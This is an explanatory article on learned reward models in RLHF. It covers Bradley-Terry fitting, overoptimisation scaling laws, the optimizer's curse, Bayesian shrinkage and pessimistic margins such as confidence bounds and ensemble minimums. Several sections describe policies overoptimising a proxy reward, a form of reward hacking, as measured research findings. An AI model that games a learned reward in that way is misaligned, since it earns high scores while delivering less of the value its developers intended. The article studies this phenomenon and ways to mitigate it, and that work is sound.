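# Pessimism and conservatism in optimising against uncertain learned reward models

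## Learned reward models and the problem of unknown error

A learned reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each output of an AI system a numerical score, imitating the judgements of people or other AI systems. Developers of language models rely on these scores because training requires far more judgements than people have time to make. The score is an estimate of the true reward, which is the output's actual value by the standard the developers wanted to capture. For some outputs the score differs from the true reward, and nobody can list those outputs in advance. One response is pessimism, which means optimising a deliberately low estimate of the reward instead of the average estimate, so that outputs with doubtful scores rank lower relative to those with well-supported scores. A system can also behave cautiously without any such rule, and it is often impossible to tell why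 from its choices alone.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

The usual training data are pairwise comparisons. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. To turn these marks into scores, developers assume that a hidden reward drives the choices, usually through the Bradley-Terry formula, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write as

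$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response one point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and one three points ahead wins 95 per cent. Fitting means adjusting the parameters of a neural network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

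The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding five points to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no predicted choice, so comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves this and also proves that two reward functions that differ only by such constants lead to the same best policy. A score of 1.3 therefore means nothing until someone chooses a zero, and a convenient choice is the average score of the responses that the system gave before optimisation.

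The free constant complicates any attempt to measure uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the variance of the score for the preferred response averaged 4.71, but the variance of the gap between preferred and rejected responses averaged only 0.09. The scores differed almost entirely because of where each model's zero lay, which doesn't affect the choice between responses. On chat prompts the figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so there the models did differ in how much better they rated one response than the other.

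### From scores to a policy

A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A language model is one. Optimisation starts from a reference policy, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of responses drawn from the new policy. Maximising it alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response. The second term, the reference penalty, penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one concentrates on responses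 that the reference policy seldom gives. The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of reward points subtracted per unit of divergence.

This problem has a known exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this solution. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their scores differ by 0.3, the optimised policy gives the higher-scoring one about 1.35 times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 20 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$.

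In practice, developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes many small updates that raise the probability of responses with high scores. The whole procedure, from comparisons to updates, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Best-of-n selection takes less compute than further training because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the standard formula for the resulting KL divergence from the starting policy, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 0.19 for two samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Since only the ranking matters, stretching or compressing the scale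 of the scores has no effect on best-of-n, though it would change the balance between reward and penalty in the objective above. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that at the same average reward, PPO had moved further from the starting policy than best-of-n, while human raters judged the outputs about equally good. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to quite different amounts of optimisation.

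### Ignorance about the reward and chance in the outcome

The probability in the Bradley-Terry formula predicts how raters would split over a pair of responses, not how reliable that prediction is. A prediction of 57 per cent means that raters would split 57 to 43, and it can be based on a thousand similar comparisons or on none. Hahami and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward model, which gives each response a single score, does not indicate how far to trust that score.

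The missing quantity is a measure of the evaluator's ignorance of the response's true reward, which has a definite value. More comparisons of the right sort would reduce this ignorance, but chance in the outcome would remain even with perfect knowledge. If a medical chatbot recommends a treatment that helps seven patients in ten, someone who knew the recommendation's exact average value would still not know whether the treatment will help the next patient.

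The distinction matters most when the chatbot repeats its advice. If it gives that same advice to a million people, the luck of individual patients averages out, but an error in the reward model does not, because the model overrates the advice every time. (Errors on a million different prompts might partly cancel if they were independent.) The uncertainty at issue in reward modelling is mainly ignorance. A common way to estimate it is to train several reward models separately on the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. Their disagreement is used to estimate the spread, which is the standard deviation of the plausible values of an output's true reward. The estimate can be too low, since models with the same training data can make the same mistake.

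### Overoptimisation

The highest of many noisy scores is, on average, an overestimate. Overoptimisation occurs when developers optimise a learned reward so hard that its score rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Researchers had often seen this before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues used those labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score as each language model moved away from its starting point.

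"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed $d(a - b\,d)$ for best-of-n and $d(a - b \log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately in each case. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, so optimising too far can lose the entire gain. The paper chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

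Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size made little difference to where the gold score peaked, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. More surprisingly, raising $\beta$, the weight on the reference penalty, made training settle earlier on the same curve and gave no better gold score at any given distance, so the penalty worked much like early stopping. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

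If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a high proxy score would overstate the gold score. A higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, though, so the curve would flatten without turning down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike anything in the training data, where the link between proxy and gold weakens. For example, a proxy may have learned to favour longer answers because they happened to be better in its training data. Their set-up also leaves out the gap between what labellers mark and what people want, because the gold model is correct by definition.

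Researchers have since found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes directly on comparisons, using three methods, and found that the win rate (with GPT-4 as the judge) rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. Some runs peaked after a quarter of the data. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward comes from written grading criteria, a medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 of training and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent.

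It is less settled how general the pattern is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, but it depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant. Such a proxy ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards in many small artificial environments, and the true reward dropped under stronger optimisation in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The figure depends on how they generated the rewards and is weak evidence about language models, but it shows that the decline is not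 automatic.

More comparison data raises the true reward that optimisation can reach, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the gain in true reward that grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 per cent. The peak gold scores fitted the predicted curve closely, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxies, and the gold standard was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, credits Wolf and colleagues with finding that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh labels also slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each round.

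A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it will work for training a policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared language models that judge pairs of stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but judges that answered outright produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and the ratings came from a learned 32-billion-parameter judge. The same experiments suggest that moving further from the reference policy is not always harmful. Cutting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, which loosened the constraint, raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122 Elo points, a scale computed from pairwise wins.

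### Two responses and four explanations

Suppose a system must choose between two responses to the same prompt, with rewards measured so that the reference policy's average is zero. The steady response has an average estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the uncertain response has an average of 1.3 with a standard deviation of 1.0. A system that compares only the averages will choose the uncertain response. But if the plausible values follow independent normal distributions, that response has about a 38 per cent chance of being the worse of the two and about a 10 per cent chance of being worse than the reference average.

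A system that picks the steady response looks risk-averse. At least four things could have produced that choice:

- Belief correction. The 1.3 may be a raw, noisy score, and moving it towards what was expected beforehand may bring it below 1.0. No dislike of risk is involved.
- An explicit margin, a deduction for uncertainty that someone wrote into the decision rule.
- Curvature in the value of reward. If extra reward brings diminishing returns, a possible gain adds less than an equal loss takes away.
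- The reference penalty. The reference policy may give the steady response far more often, in which case leaving it is expensive whatever the spread.

The economic term "risk premium" seems to fit, but it does not distinguish between these causes. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain reward is the sure reward that a decision rule ranks equal to it, and the risk premium is the average reward minus the certainty equivalent, whatever causes the gap. If the system ranks the uncertain response, with its average of 1.3, equal to a sure 0.9, the risk premium is 0.4. In the textbook case of a person who turns down a fair bet, the premium comes entirely from the curvature of the person's utility function, with no separate deduction for uncertainty. Belief correction creates an apparent premium only for an observer who measures from the uncorrected 1.3. An observer who sees only that the system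 chose the steady response cannot work out the size of the premium, only that something lowered the uncertain response's standing by at least 0.3 more than it lowered the steady one's.

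## When only the average estimate should matter

A system meant to maximise expected reward should choose the uncertain response in the example above, which averages 1.3, over the steady one, which averages 1.0. The uncertain response could turn out badly, but its average already includes the bad values, weighted by their probability, so a further deduction would count them twice.

### Why the spread drops out

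Let $D$ be the data and let $m(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) \mid D]$ be the posterior mean, the average of the true reward over everything that still seems possible after seeing the data. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[m(x,y)\big].$$

The two averages can be taken in either order because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards of individual responses. The weights are the policy's probabilities, which don't depend on which reward function is true. Two people who agree on the mean reward of every response will therefore rank all policies in the same order, even if one is much more uncertain than the other.

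Adding the reference penalty doesn't change this. The penalty is the same under every reward function, so the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{m(x,y)/\beta}$. Uncertainty about the reward's zero point doesn't affect this policy either.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proves the corresponding result for tasks with many steps. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour, so the paper uses a probability distribution over them. Under a fixed policy $\pi$, the total discounted reward from a starting state $s$ is $w(s,\pi) \cdot R$, where $R$ lists the reward of each state and $w$ lists the expected number of visits to each, with later visits counting for less. The average of $w \cdot R$ over possible reward functions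 is $w \cdot \mathbb{E}[R]$. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward function therefore has the highest expected value from every starting state, and finding it requires solving only one ordinary planning problem.

The theorem as printed is slightly too broad. It covers any norm for combining the losses at different states into one number, but the proof works only if the losses are added up. A norm that gives extra weight to the largest loss is nonlinear, so the argument for ignoring spread doesn't apply, and a different policy can be best. With two equally likely reward functions, for example, it can be better to risk two losses under the same function than one loss under each, even if the expected sum is slightly higher.

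In full, the argument needs four premises:

- The score is a posterior mean, and not a number that someone fitted to data and took at face value.
- The beliefs behind the score are calibrated, and the true reward is among the possibilities they cover.
- Value is linear in reward, so that gaining a point is always worth as much as losing a point costs.
- The system can learn nothing more before it acts.

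### Fitted scores

An ordinary reward model's score is not an average over possible rewards, because the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, as described earlier. Suppose response A beats response B in their only comparison, and there is no other data on either. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that result becomes more probable as the gap between the two scores grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Starting from a normal prior on each reward, with mean 0 and variance 1, and averaging over the possible rewards would instead give a gap of about 0.7. In practice a neural network's gap stays finite because the network has to score similar responses similarly and because training stops at some point, but neither limit involves averaging over possible rewards.

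This matters for a common argument in favour of pessimism. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) describe two responses, one with a slightly higher estimated reward and much greater uncertainty. They call it "more reasonable" to choose the less uncertain one. If the estimates were posterior means, a system that maximises expected reward would still choose the response with the higher estimate. But the estimates are maximum-likelihood fits, and the less uncertain response may well have the higher posterior mean. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also argues for pessimism by comparing it with a "greedy" policy, which takes the highest score, and that score is also a maximum-likelihood fit. Neither example therefore shows that a posterior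 mean should be lowered to allow for uncertainty.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimates can be right on average for every response and still be too high, on average, for the response with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this problem for managers who rank projects by estimated value. In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates are unbiased with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who picks that option expects 0.85 more than its true value, on average.

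The excess depends on how many candidates there are and how noisy the estimates are. If every candidate has the same true reward and the errors are independent and normal, the highest score exceeds the truth by the following amounts on average:

| Number of candidates | Noise s.d. 0.5 | Noise s.d. 1 | Noise s.d. 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.77 | 3.53 |
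| 30 | 1.02 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 3.24 | 6.48 |

Doubling the noise doubles the excess, while each added candidate raises it by less than the one before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies pessimism in best-of-n selection, gives $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ as an upper limit on the average maximum of $n$ standard normal values. For a thousand values, this limit is about 3.7.

Real differences between the options reduce the excess, because the choice then depends less on noise. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the size of this effect in their original simulation. With three options, each better than the next by one standard deviation of the noise, the average excess is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22) and the manager picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. When the steps are twice as large, the average excess falls to 0.21 and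 the manager picks the best option 92 per cent of the time.

A decision can be good even if its result is disappointing. Suppose the candidates' true rewards and the noise in their scores both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 4 candidates has an average score of 1.46 and an average true reward of 0.73, while the best-scoring of 16 has averages of 2.50 and 1.25. The average score is twice the average true reward in both cases, but the larger search still finds a better response on average. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, similarly argues that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast of what the choice will deliver, and that the choice itself may still be right.

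### Belief correction

The choice can go wrong when some scores are noisier than others, because a noisy score has more chance of being the highest by luck. Belief correction deals with this by moving each score towards what was expected beforehand, and moving the noisier ones further. If the prior belief about a reward is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and the score equals the true reward plus independent normal noise with variance $e^2$, then

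$$\text{posterior mean} = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(\text{score} - \mu).$$

If the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a response that scores 1.0 with a noise variance of 0.25 has a posterior mean of $1.0 \times 1/1.25 = 0.8$. A response that scores 2.0 with a noise variance of 4 has a posterior mean of $2.0 \times 1/5 = 0.4$. The second response therefore ranks higher on raw score but lower on posterior mean, even though the calculation includes no penalty for risk. It still has about a 34 per cent chance of being the better response.

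The correction could also explain a preference for the steady response in the opening example. If 1.0 and 1.3 are raw scores with noise of standard deviation 0.2 and 1.0, the same prior shrinks them to 0.96 and 0.65. If they are already posterior means, they need no correction, and the uncertain response still scores higher. A developer who doesn't know which kind of number the reward model produces can't tell which response has the higher expected reward.

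Belief correction can raise a score as well as lower it. A response that scores −2.0 with a noise variance of 4 moves up to −0.4, because part of its bad score was probably noise. A rule that subtracts a margin for uncertainty would instead lower the score further.

When the beliefs are right, choosing the response with the highest posterior mean removes the winner's curse completely. The choice uses only information that the posterior mean already includes, so the expected true reward of the chosen response, given the data, is its posterior mean, however many candidates there were. No other rule that uses the same data can do better on average, because it cannot pick a response with a higher posterior mean. This correction can therefore improve decisions as well as forecasts, while some other remedies improve only forecasts. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*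 (2025) points out that adjusting a policy's estimated benefit after training cannot make an ineffective policy effective.

Belief correction alone can produce what looks like a safety margin. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. Let $\mu$ now be the average true effect of a rewrite. With independent noise, the posterior mean of a rewrite's effect is positive only when its measured gain exceeds $-\mu\, e^2/s^2$. If rewrites lower accuracy by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the measurement has a standard error of 4, then a rewrite must appear to gain more than 8 points before it is worth keeping. This threshold includes no added caution, because it follows from the knowledge that most rewrites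 do harm.

Hu and Tang also tested the correction on rewrites of a simple instruction. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of further rewrites improved on the version they would replace, depending on the setting. With 16 test items, the winners' measured lead over the average rewrite was too large by 5.0 points on average. Correcting it with estimates of the noise and of the real differences between rewrites brought the average to within 0.6 points of the lead on separate test items. However, the estimate from a single run was imprecise, and where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, the normal model made scores look more reliable than they were. Over complete runs, the rule based on posterior means did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. These runs reused the same test items, which breaks the assumption of fresh noise at each step.

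### Calibration where the optimiser looks

Beliefs are calibrated if, among all responses with the same posterior mean, the true reward averages that value. A reward model can be calibrated on ordinary responses but not on the responses that training produces. Suppose that of every hundred responses with a score of 5, ninety-nine have a true reward of about 5.06 and one has a hidden flaw and a true reward of −1. The average is 5, so the score looks calibrated. If training then steers the policy towards the flaw, responses with the flaw still score 5, but their true reward is −1.

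*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a similar warning about studies that use statistical models both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. Researchers usually defend these estimates by arguing that the models are accurate, stable or calibrated, or that a separate model trained on held-out data confirmed the gain. The paper finds that none of these defences is enough to rule out a spurious gain, even with data from a randomised trial.

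If the posterior mean systematically overestimates the reward of responses found by search, the beliefs behind it are wrong. A posterior mean conditions on everything known about the particular response, including features that mark it as unusual. If it is right for that response, it stays right no matter how long the search took to find it. But this is a very high standard, because the model has to be right about kinds of responses it may never have seen.

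*Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) considers a system that must learn from a fixed set of past decisions. It assumes that the real rewards come from the same distribution as the system's prior, and it measures average performance over many such problems. Under those conditions, as the theory predicts, choosing by posterior mean suits the goal better than subtracting a margin for uncertainty. The paper adds that the choice depends on how one measures success, because pessimism has its own guarantees for a single fixed problem, where performance isn't averaged over a prior.

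*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) supports this with a simulation in which the posterior-mean policy did better on average than the pessimistic one over problems sampled from the prior. However, the pessimistic policy was easy to beat because its margin came from a theoretical formula that subtracts about 5.2 standard deviations when there are ten features and the permitted failure rate is 5 per cent. The result is therefore good evidence against a margin of that size but much weaker evidence against a small one.

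### Value that isn't linear in reward

Suppose developers care about how often people prefer a new response to the old one, and the reward gap between them is equally likely to be 0 or 6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the new response would win half of comparisons if the gap is 0 and almost all if it is 6. Its expected win rate is therefore 75 per cent, rather than the 95 per cent implied by the average gap of 3. A response known to have a gap of 2 would win 88 per cent. A developer should choose the response with the known gap to maximise the win rate, but the uncertain one to maximise expected reward.

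The reply is to apply the argument to what people actually value. If that is the win rate, the system should average win rates, and it still needs no separate deduction for uncertainty. The spread of the estimates then affects the decision through the shape of the win-rate curve. Similarly, a robot that is unsure which of two squares gives a reward will split its time between them if each further visit to the same square brings less reward.

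Repeated errors, as in the medical chatbot's advice to a million people, are not by themselves a reason to look beyond the average estimate. They make the possible totals vary widely, but the expected total is still a million times the expected reward per person. Objecting to that spread requires believing that a very large total loss is worse than its size in points suggests, which means that value is not linear in reward. Many people believe this about disasters, so the objection is strong in practice.

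Even a goal other than expected reward doesn't automatically justify a margin. In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) studied regret, the difference between the reward a system gets and the reward of the best option. They aimed to minimise the level that regret stays below with high confidence (90 per cent in the experiments). They compared choosing the option with the highest posterior mean with choosing the one with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the mean minus a fixed multiple of the spread. An option with a wide spread may turn out to be excellent, so avoiding it can lead to high regret. In one example, a safe option has a known reward of 0, and all the others have higher means and equal spreads. If the others have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, subtracting 1.1 spreads gives each a lower bound of −0.1, so a system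 using that bound takes the safe option and gives up an average reward of 1.

In simulations by Petrik and colleagues, the standard pessimistic method did not beat the posterior mean with any size of deduction. Their own method, which directly minimises upper bounds on regret and can randomise between options, did better than both. They acknowledge that a deduction is the right tool when the goal is instead to raise the reward one can count on with high confidence. Wanting to be careful therefore doesn't determine which method to use, because avoiding a bad outcome and avoiding missing a good one can require opposite choices.

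### The chance to learn more

In the earlier example, the steady response has a mean of 1.0, and the uncertain one has a mean of 1.3 and a spread of 1.0. Here we treat these as posterior means with normal beliefs. If the system can ask a person to reveal the true reward of the uncertain response before it answers, it can give that response when its reward is above 1.0 and the steady one otherwise. The expected reward of this plan is about 1.57, compared with 1.30 for answering straight away, so asking is worth up to 0.27 points. If the uncertain response had a spread of only 0.2, asking would be worth less than 0.01 points.

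Here the spread matters even to a system that maximises only expected reward. The system asks because the response might be very good as well as because it might be bad, though asking may make it look risk-averse. If asking reduces the reward by 0.3 points, it should give the uncertain response without asking. With a margin for uncertainty, the same spread would count only as a drawback.

The argument holds despite this objection if it covers whole plans, including the questions a system asks and what it does with each answer. The expected reward of each plan is still an average over possible reward functions, and after the last answer only the new posterior means matter. But a developer who replaces the uncertain reward with its average at the start removes any reason to ask, because nobody can tell from the average alone how much an answer could change it. Assuming that no more answers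 will come is reasonable for a language model that has finished training and must respond at once. It is much less reasonable during development, when people could still label the responses on which the reward models disagree.

### When the true reward is missing from the hypotheses

The defences so far all allow uncertain beliefs but require them to include the true reward function. Suppose every reward function under consideration scores confident answers higher, while the true reward does so only when they are correct. More data will favour whichever of the wrong functions fits best. The posterior mean will then overrate confident mistakes, and the calculation will not reveal the error. A milder version of this problem occurs when the true reward is included but given too little probability. A prior that favours simple reward functions may underweight human values in this way, because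 they are complicated.

One repair is to add the missing possibility in a crude form. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the uncertain response exploits an unknown flaw and has a true reward of −10. Its mean falls from 1.3 to $0.9 \times 1.3 - 0.1 \times 10 = 0.17$. If the steady response resembles the training data and has only a 1 per cent chance of the same fault, its mean falls from 1.0 to 0.89. A system that maximises expected reward now chooses the steady response without needing a margin in its decision rule. However, someone has to supply the 10 per cent and the −10, and the data provide little evidence about either.

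Subtracting a margin can also correct a biased estimate. Suppose people check a large sample of responses and find that true rewards fall short of the stated means by half the stated spread on average. Subtracting half the spread then gives a better estimate of the true reward. The uncertain response drops to 0.8 and the steady one to 0.9. This apparent pessimism corrects a biased forecast, and its size is based on past errors rather than anyone's attitude to risk. If this is the reason for the margin, it should shrink as the forecasts improve, and disappear if checks show that the shortfall is unrelated to the spread.

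*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) may contain a case of this. It compares two policies that learn from the same past data, using a statistical model that gives every prediction a mean and a standard deviation. The first policy takes the action with the highest mean, and the second first subtracts 0.75 standard deviations from each mean. The second did better at every sample size, by 0.053 with the least data and 0.004 with the most. The past data contained little about one of the actions. With the least data, the first policy chose that action 49 per cent of the time and the second chose it 23 per cent of the time. With the most data, the figures were 2 and 0.1 per cent.

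If the model's probabilities had been right, the deduction could not have improved results averaged over the problems they describe. The gain at every sample size suggests that the means were too high for the poorly covered action, at least in this benchmark. This would fit the simulation in which the prior was right by construction and pessimism did worse, although the two experiments also used margins of very different sizes. This is one benchmark, and both policies had trained on already conservative targets, so the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of pessimism.

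The defence also needs a reason to think that the missing hypotheses would mostly rate unfamiliar responses lower, since such a response could be better than every hypothesis predicts. For language models there is some reason to expect unfamiliar responses to be worse than predicted, because a response has many more ways to go wrong than to be unexpectedly brilliant, and optimisation favours errors that raise the score. Hu and Tang's finding that most later rewrites did harm is consistent with this, though it concerns instructions rather than responses. But if developers know that unfamiliar responses tend to be worse, they can lower the prior mean for those responses without changing the decision rule. The case for a margin is then mainly practical, because measuring disagreement between reward models is easier than writing down a realistic prior for every kind of response.

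Even as a practical repair, subtracting a margin based on the spread works only if the spread is large where the mean is wrong. In the example of the confident answers, every hypothesis makes the same mistake, so the spread is small and the deduction is close to zero for the responses that need it most.

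## Rules that subtract a margin for uncertainty

Pessimistic rules all lower a response's score when its reward is uncertain, but the formula for the reduction varies. Two cautious developers can agree on which rewards are plausible and still choose different responses because they use different formulas.

### Deductions from the average

The simplest rules need two numbers for each response: $m$, the average of its plausible rewards, and $s$, their spread. The lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the spread, and the variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the spread squared:

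$$\text{lower confidence bound} = m - k\,s, \qquad \text{variance-penalised score} = m - \lambda\, s^2.$$

The developer chooses $k$ or $\lambda$, and a value of zero gives the plain average. In the earlier example, the steady response has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2, and the uncertain one has an average of 1.3 and a spread of 1.0. With $k = 1$, their lower confidence bounds are 0.8 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their variance-penalised scores are 0.98 and 0.80. The steady response ranks higher under both rules, but the uncertain one would rank higher under the first rule if $k$ were below 0.375, and under the second if $\lambda$ were below about 0.31.

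The variance penalty subtracts less than the lower confidence bound when the spread is small and more when it is large. With these settings, at a spread of 0.2, the lower confidence bound subtracts 0.2 points and the variance penalty subtracts 0.02. Both subtract 2 points at a spread of 2. At a spread of 4, the bound subtracts 4 points and the variance penalty subtracts 8.

The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer halves every score, the averages become 0.5 and 0.65 and the spreads become 0.1 and 0.5. The lower confidence bounds halve too, to 0.40 and 0.15, so the steady response still wins. But with $\lambda = 0.5$ the variance-penalised scores are now 0.495 and 0.525, so the uncertain response wins. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which calls the variance penalty uncertainty-weighted optimisation, got its best results for best-of-n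 selection with $\lambda = 0.5$. That value may not suit reward models with a different scale.

Raising either coefficient can also compensate for a spread estimate that is too small. If the real spread is always twice the estimate, doubling $k$ or quadrupling $\lambda$ restores the intended margin. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for such errors. A large coefficient is therefore poor evidence that the developer was especially averse to risk.

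### Rules based on the worst cases

An ensemble gives each response several scores, $R_1, \dots, R_K$, and the most obvious cautious choice is to use the lowest one, $\min_i R_i$. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* calls this worst-case optimisation. If at least one model doesn't overestimate a response's true reward, the minimum doesn't either, and the developer has no coefficient to set.

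When a rule takes the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, the number of models acts like a coefficient on the margin. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean with two models, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. A developer who adds models to measure the uncertainty better also makes the rule more pessimistic, perhaps without meaning to.

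With two models, the minimum is exactly a lower confidence bound. For any two scores $a$ and $b$,

$$\min(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2}.$$

The lower of two scores equals their mean minus half the distance between them. For example, scores of 0.9 and 1.7 have a mean of 1.3 and are 0.8 apart, and $1.3 - 0.4 = 0.9$. Half the distance is also the standard deviation of the two scores, because each lies that far from the mean. The minimum is therefore the mean minus one standard deviation.

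*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) proves this identity for methods that train simulated robots. In these methods, one network, the critic, estimates the value of actions, and another, the actor, chooses actions with high estimates. Two popular versions train a pair of critics and use the lower estimate. The identity shows that this subtracts a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, which makes it pessimistic. The multiplier is 1 only if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of scores. Many statistics programs divide by one less than that number, so the standard deviation of two scores is $|a-b|/\sqrt{2}$ and the multiplier is about 0.71, as *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) notes.

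The best margin can be larger than one standard deviation. When Ciosek and colleagues tuned the multiplier on four simulated robots, they arrived at 3.65 or 2.54, depending on how often they updated the networks. They also added the same spread to the mean when choosing which actions to try during training, because a system that always follows the lower bound can avoid the actions that would show the bound to be too low.

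With three or more scores, the minimum is no longer a fixed number of standard deviations below the mean. The scores 0, 0 and 3 and the scores 2, 2 and −1 both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so a lower confidence bound gives both sets the same value, but their minimums are 0 and −1. Because the minimum depends only on the lowest score, one badly trained model can cause a good response to be rejected.

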